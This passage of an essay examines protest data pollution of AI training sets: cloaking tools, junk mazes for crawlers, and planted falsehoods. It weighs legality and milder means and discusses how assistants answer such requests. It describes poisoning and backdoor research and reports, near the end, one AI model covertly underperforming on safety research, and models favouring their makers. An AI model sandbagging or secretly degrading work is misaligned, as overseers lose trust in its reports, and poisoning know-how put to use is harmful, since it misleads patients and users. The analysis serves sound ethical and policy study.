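*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that people who alter their data may run a risk, so a group wants some assurance of success before it starts. The paper offers ways for members to estimate their chances from the data they already hold. These estimates are also morally useful, because a group can use them to show that it had a reasonable prospect of success.

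All this applies to programs that choose from a fixed list of labels and train on the data as it arrives. A chatbot's developer filters the data first, and nobody posting on the open web knows what share of the remaining data is theirs. A company can also unintentionally weaken a group's influence by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Crowding Out The Noise* found this protection can impede collective action.

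### Several groups at once

Real protests rarely consist of one disciplined group. In earlier experiments, Karan and colleagues found that two groups using the same signal for different purposes greatly reduced each other's success. Sometimes both groups failed even when they used different signals, apparently because the program couldn't distinguish them.

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extended the guarantee to any number of groups by subtracting a penalty for competition. If the program is as good as it can be, the penalty is the overlap between the groups' signals multiplied by the size of the rival groups relative to one's own. Groups that want the same result don't count as rivals. Suppose a second group, also with 1% of the CVs, wants a different job for its members, and a fifth of its CVs look like the first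 group's. The first group's guarantee drops from about 95% to about 75%. If the rival group is three times as large, the guarantee drops to about 35%.

A group usually doesn't know what the others are planning, so the 2026 paper gives guarantees that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the rest. The guarantees held in its tests on synthetic and US Census data. Even so, artists, writers and anonymous engineers who pollute data for their own reasons can't assume that their efforts will add up. Their efforts might if they only want to damage models, but groups that want a model to learn something in particular have to coordinate.

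### What companies have done in response

Developers have reacted to polluted data, and the clearest reactions are defensive. DuckDuckGo corrected its false answer about Trump, and TildeOpen's developers filtered Russian pages. The study of 250 documents, which Anthropic's researchers helped to run, calls in its summary for more work on defences. None of these steps paid artists or gave them a say in how companies use their work.

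Companies have also made changes that protesters wanted, but it is hard to tell why. Since October 2026 Anthropic has honoured a general signal for "no AI training". By then artists had been using Nightshade for more than two years, but companies had also faced lawsuits, new regulation and widespread blocking. More than a million customers of the internet company Cloudflare had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. It is also hard to tell why companies license data. OpenAI signed a six-year deal for Shutterstock's pictures and other data in July 2023, half a year before Nightshade came out, so a later deal need not be a response to the tool.

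There is clearer evidence that users influenced a company by leaving WhatsApp in 2021, but they didn't pollute any data. Before crediting pollution with similar influence, we would want a company's statement or internal documents, or at least signs that developers pay more for licences in fields where many people use pollution tools than in fields where few do.

Just by filtering out polluted pages, a company may give some protesters what they want. If it drops an artist's cloaked pictures or stops crawling a site that serves it junk, it leaves the artist's or site owner's work alone. But filtering doesn't help campaigners who hoped to make the company's models worse.

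## Whether milder and lawful means would do

If an artist only wants developers not to use her pictures, and a less harmful method would work as well, cloaking the pictures fails the requirement of necessity. In late 2026 she could refuse crawlers permission, block them, take her work offline, sell a licence, bargain through a union or go to court. A large publisher can do nearly all of this, but an unknown illustrator often can't.

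### Asking crawlers to stay away

The easiest step is to refuse crawlers in robots.txt. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey it. Over 40 days they recorded visits to 36 websites run by their university, and on one busy site they posted three increasingly strict versions of the file for two weeks each. The 130 bots that identified themselves complied less as the rules became stricter. OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot respected a complete ban, while ByteDance's Bytespider and Perplexity's bot mostly didn't. Some of the violations may have come from other programs posing as well-known bots.

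Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, found much the same on their test sites. Bytespider was the only major training crawler that ignored the file, though most of the bots that fetch pages for AI assistants also ignored it. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* that in August 2026 ChatGPT's page-fetching bot was still reaching sites that had refused it. The bot makes those visits to answer users' questions, not to collect training data. An artist who objects only to training therefore has less reason to distrust the big American companies' crawlers than one who objects to any use by AI.

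Many artists can't use robots.txt. Liu and colleagues found that 59% of the 203 artists they surveyed had never heard of it. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of those eight, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit the file. Squarespace offered a switch for refusing AI crawlers, which 17% of its artists had turned on. ArtStation, which hosted a fifth of the sites, offered neither option.

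Whether a site refuses AI training also depends heavily on its hosting service's default. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked more than 3.4 million sites in five countries and found that the share refusing ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Refusals appeared on 60% to 95% of a service's sites when the service set them by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to switch them on. A developer therefore can't infer from a missing refusal that the owner agrees. Popular sites refuse more often. Of the 6,368 leading sites with a readable robots.txt file in AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* (2026), 16.8% refused GPTBot.

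Robots.txt is also weak because it applies to a website rather than a picture. If a fan reposts an illustration on a blog that admits every crawler, the refusal on the artist's site doesn't protect that copy. Opt-out registers are meant to solve this by listing works instead of sites. The company Spawning has also introduced ai.txt, a file that software reads when it downloads an image, so an owner can change her mind about pictures whose addresses are already in a dataset. Both methods work only if developers choose to check them.

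Refusing crawlers also has side effects. Lawenda cites research in which 60.0% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If developers comply, they lose more reputable news than misinformation. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment, cites a warning that publishers who fear commercial crawlers also shut out archives and researchers. These are real drawbacks, but refusing a crawler does not expose anyone to false information.

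### Blocking them

A site owner can also set her server to block crawlers, or have a company such as Cloudflare block them, as more than a million of its customers had done by July 2025. Blocking doesn't depend on the cooperation of the crawler's operator, and it often costs the site owner little.

Blocking depends on recognising the crawler. *terms.txt* recounts that in August 2025 Cloudflare caught Perplexity using undeclared names and changing networks to fetch pages from sites that had refused its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Liu and colleagues found that the blocking services they tested missed some AI crawlers and couldn't stop Google or Meta from training on a site's pages. Google lets owners refuse AI training in robots.txt, but it uses the same crawler to collect pages for training and for search, so an owner who blocks that crawler disappears from Google's results,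 which few illustrators can do without.

The security company DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let in all ten (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). DataDome sells protection against bots, so it has a reason to make the problem look large. Even so, the result suggests that many owners who complain of crawlers haven't yet tried to block them.

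### Hiding the work or selling it

A paywall or a login keeps out most crawlers, and a newspaper with subscribers may want one anyway, but an illustrator who lives on commissions needs strangers to see her pictures. Artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues had compromised by posting less, posting at lower resolution, or moving from Instagram to Cara, a platform they thought protected them better. These measures harm nobody else, but the artist loses customers, and necessity doesn't require someone to give up her living to spare a company a small inconvenience. Taking pictures down also doesn't remove the copies that crawlers have already made.

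Licensing works well for organisations with a lot to sell. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites dropped their explicit restrictions on GPTBot, and Liu and colleagues found that many belonged to publishers that had signed deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Some of the deals also require OpenAI to link to the publisher's pages. But AI companies have little reason to negotiate with one illustrator over forty pictures, and the company that signs a deal isn't always the one that did the work. Stack Exchange, for example, sold answers that its users had written.

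She could bargain collectively, as the Writers Guild of America did for its members in 2023. But the guild negotiates for studio employees. American competition law treats freelancers as separate businesses, so those who agree on a price among themselves risk breaking the law. In practice they need a collecting society, or a platform willing to act for them.

### Going to court

Three writers began the most successful lawsuit so far. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement, under which Anthropic will pay about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the books. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American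 copyright case. Because it was a class action, an obscure novelist could receive the same sum per book as a famous one without hiring a lawyer.

The settlement doesn't establish a right to refuse training. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal, but that Anthropic had wrongly taken millions of books from pirate websites. An illustrator can't rely on the piracy finding if a crawler copied her pictures from her public portfolio.

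American cases mostly depend on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Alsup's decision and another in June 2025, *Kadrey v. Meta*, both favoured the developer on training, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that each ruling was limited to the evidence in its own case. The judge in *Kadrey* ruled for Meta largely because the authors hadn't shown that its model damaged the market for their books, and he left room for others to try to show such harm.

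On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit decided the other way. Ross Intelligence had trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. The court held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and rejected Ross's fair use defence. It was the first American appeal court to rule on AI training, but it called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" because Ross had built a competing product, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. Madigan (2026), who writes for a group that represents copyright owners, reads the ruling as a warning to chatbot makers in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court got copyright law wrong. A search tool that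 competes with its source is quite different from a general chatbot, so neither side can be sure how widely the ruling applies.

The case most likely to show whether lawful means would do is in New York, where *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. In early November they were waiting for a ruling that would cover 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the federal government has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability.

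For an individual, a lawsuit is slow and expensive. An American illustrator generally has to register a picture with the US Copyright Office before she can sue over it. If she registers only after the copying begins, she usually can't claim the fixed damages that make a small case worth a lawyer's time. She must also show that the developer copied her work, which is hard when companies don't publish their training data. eDiscovery Today's *Data Poisoning* reports that some companies hide unique phrases in their content, which they can use as evidence if a model repeats one. An odd but true phrase misleads nobody, so for a writer who mainly wants proof, it is a milder means than poisoning the data.

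### European rights

European law gives refusals more force. The European Union lets anyone mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. In the EU, a line in a robots.txt file may therefore express a right that the law protects. Kim and colleagues say robots.txt isn't legally binding, which is true of the file as a technical standard, but *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research arguing that people who ignore it may face legal consequences.

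The AI Act also requires these developers to publish a summary of their training content. Under the official template, they have to name only the websites that supplied the most, so a newspaper may be listed but an illustrator with a small portfolio probably won't be. The European Commission enforces these duties, so the illustrator can only complain and wait, or sue under her own country's copyright law. Europeans still have better recourse than most Americans against a crawler that ignores their wishes, so they have less need for self-help.

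### Altering one's own files

The artist in case B, who cloaks her own pictures, faces little legal risk. Copyright law leaves her free to alter them, and she has no contract with a developer who copies them from her site. A client who had paid for an unaltered picture could complain, but she can send that client a clean file. Stuff's republication of the Monash academics' article mentions Silverer, a tool that Monash University built with the Australian Federal Police. It lets people alter their own photographs so that others can't use them in deepfakes. The police would be unlikely to help build such a tool if using it were illegal in Australia, but that doesn't settle the law in other countries.

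The site owner in case C also acts on her own property, serving junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal. Cloudflare offers a respectable version of this, Labyrinth, which feeds fake pages to unwanted crawlers. Her position is less certain than the artist's because she intends to burden someone else's computer.

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to knowingly send information or code to a computer and so intentionally damage it without permission. Damage includes harm to the integrity of data. Lawyers could argue about how nearly every part of this applies. The site owner did not break into anything, and the crawler visited her site against her stated wishes. But if she wrote the junk to corrupt a model, a prosecutor might say that she used the crawler to deliver it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking* (2018), by specialists in law, computer security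 and machine learning, uses this statute as its main example to explain how attacks on learning systems challenge the usual idea of hacking as breaking in.

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 may fit poisoning more closely. It covers unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair the reliability of data in a computer, or is reckless about doing so. A court would still have to decide whether publishing a page counts as an act in relation to the developer's computer, and whether that act is unauthorised when the developer sent its own crawler to fetch the page.

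### Planting material on other people's sites

The campaigner in case D, who posts false facts or faulty code in places that people read and models are trained on, faces the same statutes with fewer defences, because the forum or code library isn't hers. She has normally accepted the site's terms of service, which probably forbid deliberate falsehoods or harmful code. The site can delete her posts and close her account. In 2024, some Stack Overflow users edited or deleted their own answers in protest at the site's deal with OpenAI, and the site restored answers and suspended users. The Monash academics think interfering with a model would probably breach the AI company's terms too, though those bind only people who have agreed to them.

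She might also have to compensate anyone she injures. Courts generally ask whether a careful person would have foreseen the harm, and someone who invents a drug dose could hardly deny that the harm was foreseeable. American law protects much false speech. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and the court held that its publisher had no duty to check the facts. But that publisher hadn't known about the errors, whereas the campaigner wrote hers on purpose. Her best protection is that a patient would struggle to trace a chatbot's mistake to her page.

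The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take appropriate measures against tampering with training data. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in *The National Law Review* in July 2026, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. These duties don't make the individual poisoner a criminal, but they do mean that a developer who checks nothing may share the blame for a bad answer, though the person who planted it remains responsible.

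No prosecutor or AI company appears to have taken anyone to court for polluting training data in protest. This is only weak evidence that it is lawful, because developers have other reasons not to sue. They can rarely tell who wrote a bad page, most protest pollution seems to do too little damage to justify a lawsuit, and suing an illustrator over her own pictures would bring bad publicity. A campaigner whose faulty code brought down a hospital's software would be much more likely to be sued or prosecuted.

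### Self-help and its limits

Lawyers use "self-help" to mean the steps people may take to protect their rights without going to court, such as putting up a fence. Bick (2024), in *Law Journal Newsletters*, calls poisoning AI a "legal self-help technique" for securing AI data and programs. He describes the algorithm itself producing chosen errors, which fits a company protecting its own system much better than an outsider corrupting someone else's.

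The law also limits what people may do to trespassers. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), an Iowa couple had rigged a shotgun to the bedroom door of an empty farmhouse, and it badly wounded a man who had broken in to steal. The court made them pay him damages because nobody may use that much force merely to protect property. Data pollution is very different from a shotgun, but the same reasoning applies. Worthless junk is like a fence, but a dangerous falsehood is more like a trap that may well injure someone other than the trespasser.

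Companies that poison their own content can fail to distinguish between scrapers and human readers. eDiscovery Today describes organisations that add small factual errors to their pages to spoil scraped copies. Human readers, who may have paid for the page, get the same errors.

### When the alternatives run out

The strength of the case for pollution depends on who is collecting the data and what the owner can do about it. GPTBot and ClaudeBot have obeyed clear refusals in tests, so a site owner who can edit her robots.txt file has little need to feed them junk. She has a much stronger case for feeding it to a crawler that reads her refusal and ignores it, or disguises itself to get past a block. By then she has tried milder means, and the operator can't claim not to know that she refused, but she still needs some reason to think that junk will help.

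An artist on ArtStation, by contrast, can't refuse AI crawlers in robots.txt because her host doesn't let her, and it would be unfair to hold that against her. She can still mark her pictures "NoAI", which adds a machine-readable request not to train on them, and cloak them as well. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 71% of the 169 artists who had taken action against AI used Glaze, which was probably easier for many of them than changing host. A publisher with a legal department, a paywall and a licensing offer can't claim that its options are so limited.

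None of this helps the campaigner in case D much. A false drug dose on a health forum doesn't protect an illustrator whose refusal Bytespider ignored, and companies that respected such refusals may collect the false dose too. If she wants to slow AI down, her milder means are political, such as campaigning, voting and supporting lawsuits. These are slow and may fail, but the settlement with Anthropic and the European rules show that they can bind AI companies.

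### What illegality adds

People disagree deeply about AI, and the law lets them settle such disputes without each side enforcing its own view. Someone who breaks the law claims an exemption that she would probably refuse her opponents. Other people also rely on the law. A hospital that buys software assumes that strangers are not allowed to tamper with it, and a volunteer who runs a forum assumes that members will follow its rules. So illegality counts against polluting training data even when the cause is good, and it counts more heavily when a court or regulator would have heard the complaint.

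How much a method's lawfulness counts depends on the law in question. A statute that protects hospitals from sabotage deserves more respect than terms of service that a company wrote by itself and can change at will. How settled the law is also matters. A site owner who reasonably believes that her junk pages are lawful isn't defying the law, even if a court later disagrees with her.

Being legal wouldn't make the campaigner's act legitimate either. If no statute covered her false drug dose, she would still have deceived the people who read it. If the New York court decides that training is fair use, developers may be free to copy an artist's public pictures, but the ruling won't require the artist to post clean ones.

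## How an AI assistant should answer requests to pollute training data

An AI assistant can do much of the work of polluting training data, such as setting up a cloaking tool, writing the server rules that send a crawler into a maze, or producing a thousand false pages in an afternoon. It also gives much the same answer to everyone who makes a similar request, so its answer works more like a public rule than one friend's advice. The company that built the assistant is often one of those whose training data the user wants to pollute.

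### Help, refuse or judge the act

An assistant could help with these requests because people may defend what is theirs. OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec (2025), describe the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers", and people don't have to justify their cause to use a tool such as a text editor. When companies with skilled engineers copy an illustrator's pictures, she may have only a chatbot to help her defend them. These are good reasons to help her cloak her drawings, but not to help her write false drug doses, since her right to defend her pictures doesn't include a right to mislead patients.

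Refusing every request to pollute training data also has advantages. Poisoning is meant to corrupt systems that patients, programmers and scientists rely on, and a propagandist can pose as a wronged artist in one sentence. With a flat rule, users would know what to expect, and no cover story would get around it. But the assistant would also have to refuse someone who wants to send a few decoy searches, which harm hardly anyone. The rule would also serve AI companies' interests, which is a reason to be suspicious of it.

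An AI assistant should judge the particular act rather than the user's motive, using the same conditions that apply to obfuscation and self-defence. It should consider what would be false, who would come across it, and whether the company could avoid it by respecting a refusal. It can often tell these things from the request, but it can almost never check a motive. Five hundred believable but false pages about a medicine would mislead patients whether a protester or a rival drug company asked for them. Cloaking a few drawings does little harm even if the user lied about her reasons.

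This approach is less predictable than a flat rule, and users can lie about facts as well as motives, for example by claiming to own someone else's website. The assistant can choose help that would do little harm if the user's story were false. For instance, it could write pages of obvious nonsense, which would be a nuisance on the wrong website, rather than believable errors, which could injure someone.

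### What the published rules imply

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, moving away from training them on a simple list of rules, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how likely, severe and widespread a harm would be, and suggests imagining that 1,000 people had sent the same message. Anthropic doesn't apply this exercise to data pollution, but it seems fairly clear that Claude should help people cloak their pictures, because most of the thousand asking would be artists and the others could do little damage. If a thousand people asked for false pages about a medicine, Claude should decline even if 990 of them were sincere protesters, because their pages would be just as false as the rest.

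Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds users rather than the model. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, has no clause on poisoning training data. The closest clause forbids users to seed the sources from which search engines and AI systems "draw answers" with content that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. This clearly covers a network of fake news sites meant to fool a chatbot's web search. It less clearly covers pages meant for a training set, because a trained model doesn't look up its answers in those pages.

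The clause also concerns false origin, not false content. A campaigner who signed her invented drug dose with her real name might not violate it, though she would still violate a separate ban on false medical information. Another clause forbids circumventing other platforms' terms. Search engines commonly restrict automated queries, so a strict reading would stop people from using Claude to build a tool like TrackMeNot, one of the least harmful. Anthropic lists that ban under fraudulent, abusive and predatory practices, which suggests it had other conduct in mind.

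The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec doesn't include data pollution among the things its models must refuse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026, but their summaries don't mention training data. Several of the spec's general rules still apply by inference. Models must not give detailed, practical steps for illicit activities or for harming people or property, but they may give neutral facts. In one of OpenAI's examples of a good refusal, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the model declines to help with the forgery but offers to help with an appeal. An artist who asks for something harmful because she wants crawlers to leave her alone should likewise get help keeping them away.

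OpenAI also forbids its models from asking about a user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. This is sensible, because a dishonest user will give whatever answer gets the assistant to help. The assistant may still ask practical questions, such as which crawler is causing trouble or who else can see a page, since the answers affect what it should build.

OpenAI tells its models not to reinterpret their rules even if a user argues that thousands of people will otherwise die. This rule also covers requests from campaigners who believe that AI threatens humanity. An assistant can discuss the danger seriously and still decline to write poisoned data. If high stakes were enough to change its answer, anyone could get around its rules by claiming that lives were at risk. The assistant is also no better able than the campaigner to show that poisoning would make people safer.

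OpenAI's separate usage policies prohibit spam and scams. These are hard for a model to recognise because they depend on what people do with a text afterwards, so the company deals with them mainly through system-wide measures, such as acting against accounts, rather than through the model's answers.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, revised in December 2024, forbids using its models to interfere with or disrupt Google's or other people's services. Google could plausibly apply this to poisoning, though the wording fits an attack on a working service better than putting junk data on one's own website. The policy also allows exceptions where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm, but Google would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether an attack on its own training data qualified.

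### The assistant's conflict of interest

Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules against their models favouring the company that made them. In its constitution, Anthropic tells Claude not to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help people. OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue for OpenAI "or other large language model providers", and counts refusing to write a critique of the company as a violation. It also asks models to apply the same standards to similar situations. Its example is two students with different names, but the principle extends naturally to two companies.

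The companies' interests still matter to some extent. The Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm among its goals, and Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to take care not to cause Anthropic such harm through its own conduct. An assistant that wrote malicious code for a protester might well harm its maker in these ways. But that is a reason to refuse such code whoever the target is, so it can't justify refusing only when the target is the maker.

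Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also forbids people to train AI models on Claude's output without permission. The company therefore claims control over how others use its model's writing, much as artists want control over how others use their drawings. An assistant that treated Anthropic's claim as obvious and the artists' claim as unreasonable would be favoring its maker.

A simple test is to change the name of the target. If a user asks Claude to help pollute data that Anthropic collects, Claude should give the answer it would give if the collector were OpenAI, or a data broker that sells personal profiles and trains no models. The test needs the data broker because all the large AI companies benefit from clean training data, so an assistant could treat them equally and still protect the industry. If the assistant helps a user add false interests to a broker's profile of her but refuses to help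 her do the same to a chatbot company's profile, it has to identify a difference in who would be harmed. There may be no difference if she is the only person in the profile.

An assistant's answers about different companies' crawlers may differ when the facts do. ClaudeBot and GPTBot have a better record of obeying refusals than Bytespider, so a site owner has less reason to feed them junk. An assistant made by Anthropic should say this if it is relevant, even though it sounds self-serving. It should mention who made it, rely on the independent tests rather than the company's promises, and suggest that the user check her own server's records. It also should not help people harm Anthropic more readily than other companies just to look independent.

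However, changing the name only tests whether the assistant is consistent. An assistant would pass if it wrote false medical pages against every company, or if it refused to cloak anybody's pictures. The assistant still has to judge the act itself first, and the test can then show whether it favoured someone.

A developer's published rules also don't guarantee how its models will behave. *SpecEval* (2025) compared 16 models from six developers with the developers' own rules and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. In *DarkBench* (2025), Kran and colleagues gave models from five companies 660 prompts designed to bring out manipulative behaviour, including favouritism towards the developer's products, and some models behaved this way. Neither study examined requests to pollute data, but both give users reason not to rely on a developer's promises alone.

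A company can also add instructions to a conversation without showing them to the user. OpenAI pledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) not to use such messages to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0* warns that a good public rulebook is "cold comfort" if the rulebook for models used inside the company tells them to act in the company's interest.

Outsiders could test whether an assistant favours its maker by writing 400 requests for help with various polluting acts and sending each one twice, once naming the maker and once naming a rival. If the assistant refused 30% of the requests against its maker and 20% of those against the rival, the ten-point gap would be too large to attribute to chance, since the margin of error is about six points when the two sets are treated as independent samples. The researchers would also need to compare the quality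 of the help, because an assistant could agree to every request but do worse work against its maker. They would have to judge quality without knowing which company each request had named.

### Decoy searches and cloaked pictures

In case A, a woman wants her browser to send decoy searches so that a search company knows less about her. The assistant should help her, for example by explaining TrackMeNot or writing a similar tool. It should also ask what she most wants to hide, because random searches about gardening won't disguise three weeks of questions about one illness. A suitable reply might be: "I can help you set up a modest number of decoy searches. They'll blur your profile but won't hide who you are, and they may break the search engine's terms, so you may want to consider a search engine that doesn't track you."

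The assistant should keep the number of decoy searches low and leave out medical terms, in case health officials use the search records. It should decline if a user wants to send so many that the service slows down, or to send them from other people's accounts.

In case B, an artist wants to cloak her own pictures before posting them. The assistant should help her too, and the most useful thing it can add is a warning that cloaking can fail. It might say: "Yes, and I'd keep the clean originals for your clients. Researchers have got past every cloaking tool they tested, so I wouldn't post anything you'd share only if the cloak were certain to work." It can also help her mark the pictures "NoAI" and check whether her hosting service has a setting to refuse crawlers.

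The assistant should ask the artist whether she wants to stop people imitating her style or to affect image generators more widely. Glaze suits the first aim, while Nightshade may also spoil the images generated for people who have never heard of her. If she still prefers Nightshade, the assistant can reasonably help her use it, because it is a published tool, the pictures are her own, and developers can leave them out of their training data. It should decline to help her spread the damage to as many unrelated prompts as possible, since that does nothing more to protect her pictures.

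### Junk for crawlers and falsehoods for readers

The site owner in case C wants to serve junk only to crawlers that ignore her refusal. The assistant should first check her server's records with her, because many site owners have never refused the crawler they are angry with. It can write the refusal for her and then help her block any crawler that disregards it. If the problem is an overloaded server, she may not need a full ban. Anthropic's crawlers support a crawl-delay instruction to visit less often, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs*.

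If a crawler keeps coming, the assistant can help the site owner feed it junk. It might reply, "I'll help you send this crawler pages of obvious nonsense that your readers won't see. I won't put believable facts in them, because people may end up reading some of the pages." It should mention that the law is unsettled, that a maze of junk pages uses her bandwidth as well as the crawler's, and that her software might mistake a reader or a library's archiving program for the crawler.

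Anthropic's policy bans denial-of-service attacks and tools for carrying them out. A maze on her own website doesn't seem to fall under that ban, because it only answers requests that the crawler makes. But the policy doesn't mention mazes, and Anthropic might read it differently.

If she instead asks to connect her site to Poison Fountain, the assistant should decline and offer the obvious nonsense. Poison Fountain sends believable errors to crawlers in general, including those that would have obeyed a refusal. Obvious nonsense still wastes the time of crawlers that ignore a refusal, and it is much less likely to mislead anyone.

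In case D, a campaigner wants to post false facts or faulty code where people read them and models train on them. The assistant should decline, and it doesn't need to ask about her motives first, because no motive would make the pages safe. It could say, "I won't write false doses or broken code for people to find, because someone may use them. I can help you write an article about what this company did, check whether your own work is in a public training set, or draft a complaint to a regulator." If she wants the article, the assistant should make it as forceful as the facts allow, even if it is about the assistant's own maker.

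### Large numbers, medicine and automated posting

A request can become more harmful as it grows. A user who asks for one absurd story to post in a humour forum is asking for a joke, but if he asks for 10,000 variations in the style of local news, he has some other purpose. Graf and colleagues estimate that planting a backdoor through website comments would take at least 100,000 attempts. Hardly anyone has time to write so many comments, so an assistant that wrote them would supply the labour the campaign lacked. The assistant should therefore consider the whole project, even if each page looks harmless and the user asks for only a few at a time.

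The number of false items matters much less when the content is dangerous. One false dose on a health forum can injure a reader before any crawler collects it, so the assistant should refuse to write even one for publication. The same goes for a false instruction about electrical wiring, or a security flaw in code that strangers will run. OpenAI allows its models to translate or correct some restricted material that a user supplies, but that exception doesn't override its other rules. The assistant should refuse to help with a false medical page even if a campaigner wrote the first draft.

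Researchers are an exception. A team that tests filters needs examples of the false text the filters should catch, and the assistant can write some if they are clearly labelled and stay off the public web. Anthropic's ban, read literally, would prevent this because it covers creating false medical information as well as spreading it. Stating the exception in the policy would be better than leaving the model or the researchers to infer it.

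Some assistants can now act as agents that open a browser, create accounts and post. An assistant that posts a falsehood is spreading it directly, not just writing it for someone else to use. Anthropic's policy covers what agents do through browsers and other tools, and makes users responsible for those actions. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption, including to people who aren't using the assistant. Mass posting on other people's websites is disruptive, and it is hard to reverse because an archive may keep a comment after the site has deleted it.

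The assistant should decline to write hundreds of comments for unrelated forums, even if every comment is true. The moderators of a gardening forum would still have to remove 400 off-topic complaints about AI companies. The assistant can instead help the user write one comment to post under her own name, in a place where people discuss the subject.

### Explaining and debating pollution

None of these limits should stop an assistant from discussing data pollution. Students, journalists and worried developers need to know what Nightshade does and why 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. OpenAI tells its models not to avoid a topic merely because it is controversial, and to argue for almost any position on request. So if a user asks for a speech in favour of Poison Fountain, the assistant should write a good one, because the audience can hear and answer its argument, unlike an error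 hidden in a code library.

The line is harder to draw when an explanation would also serve as instructions. In OpenAI's example, a model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for but shouldn't tell a thief how to get away with shoplifting, although the two answers overlap. Similarly, the assistant can explain that filters mostly measure the form of a text and rarely its truth, because developers need to know that and researchers have published it. But it should decline to keep revising a false article to get it past a particular filter.

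Satire causes a similar problem. OpenAI allows a model to invent official statistics for a satirical article because the user doesn't expect them to be true. The same reasoning covers most of the jokes on r/poisonai. But a user who says he wants search engines to present the joke as news is hoping to reach people who expect the truth. The assistant can still write something too absurd for any reader to mistake for fact, while declining to make it look like a news report.

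### Refusing openly

An assistant that won't do something should say so, rather than appear to agree and then hand over work it has deliberately made worse. If it kept a would-be poisoner busy by writing harmless pages and letting her believe they were harmful, it would be giving her bad material that she has good reason to trust, which is what she hopes to do to the model's users.

The deception would do the most damage when the assistant had misjudged the user. An artist who received a deliberately weak cloak might post pictures she would otherwise have kept offline. If the assistant had refused, she could have used another tool or asked a friend. Honest motives wouldn't protect users, who wouldn't know which requests the assistant secretly considered suspect. A programmer who asked for help with an ordinary crawler would have to check every line in case the assistant disapproved of crawlers.

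Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it must not pass off a weaker answer as its best. The constitution also covers a case close to data pollution. If someone asks Claude to create training data that might produce a harmful model, Claude may help, decline or ask questions, but it shouldn't secretly corrupt the data. An assistant that follows this rule won't poison data on its own initiative, even for a cause that seems good.

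OpenAI's rules are slightly looser. By default, its models must not mislead users by what they say or leave out, but they may feign ignorance to protect dangerous knowledge, such as when someone asks leading questions to confirm a recipe for a chemical weapon. That exception should not be extended to advice on poisoning training data. Even a refusal may reveal something to a person testing a weapon recipe, but a campaigner learns nothing dangerous when an assistant tells her it won't write false medical pages.

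Hidden poor work is a real danger. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it.

A serious objection to open refusal is that it warns malicious users. A propagandist who is openly refused can rephrase his request or switch to another model, while one who unknowingly receives useless pages may waste a month. But a propagandist can test the pages and discover the trick, which an illustrator probably can't do. Companies can also act against abusive accounts without having the model deceive anyone.

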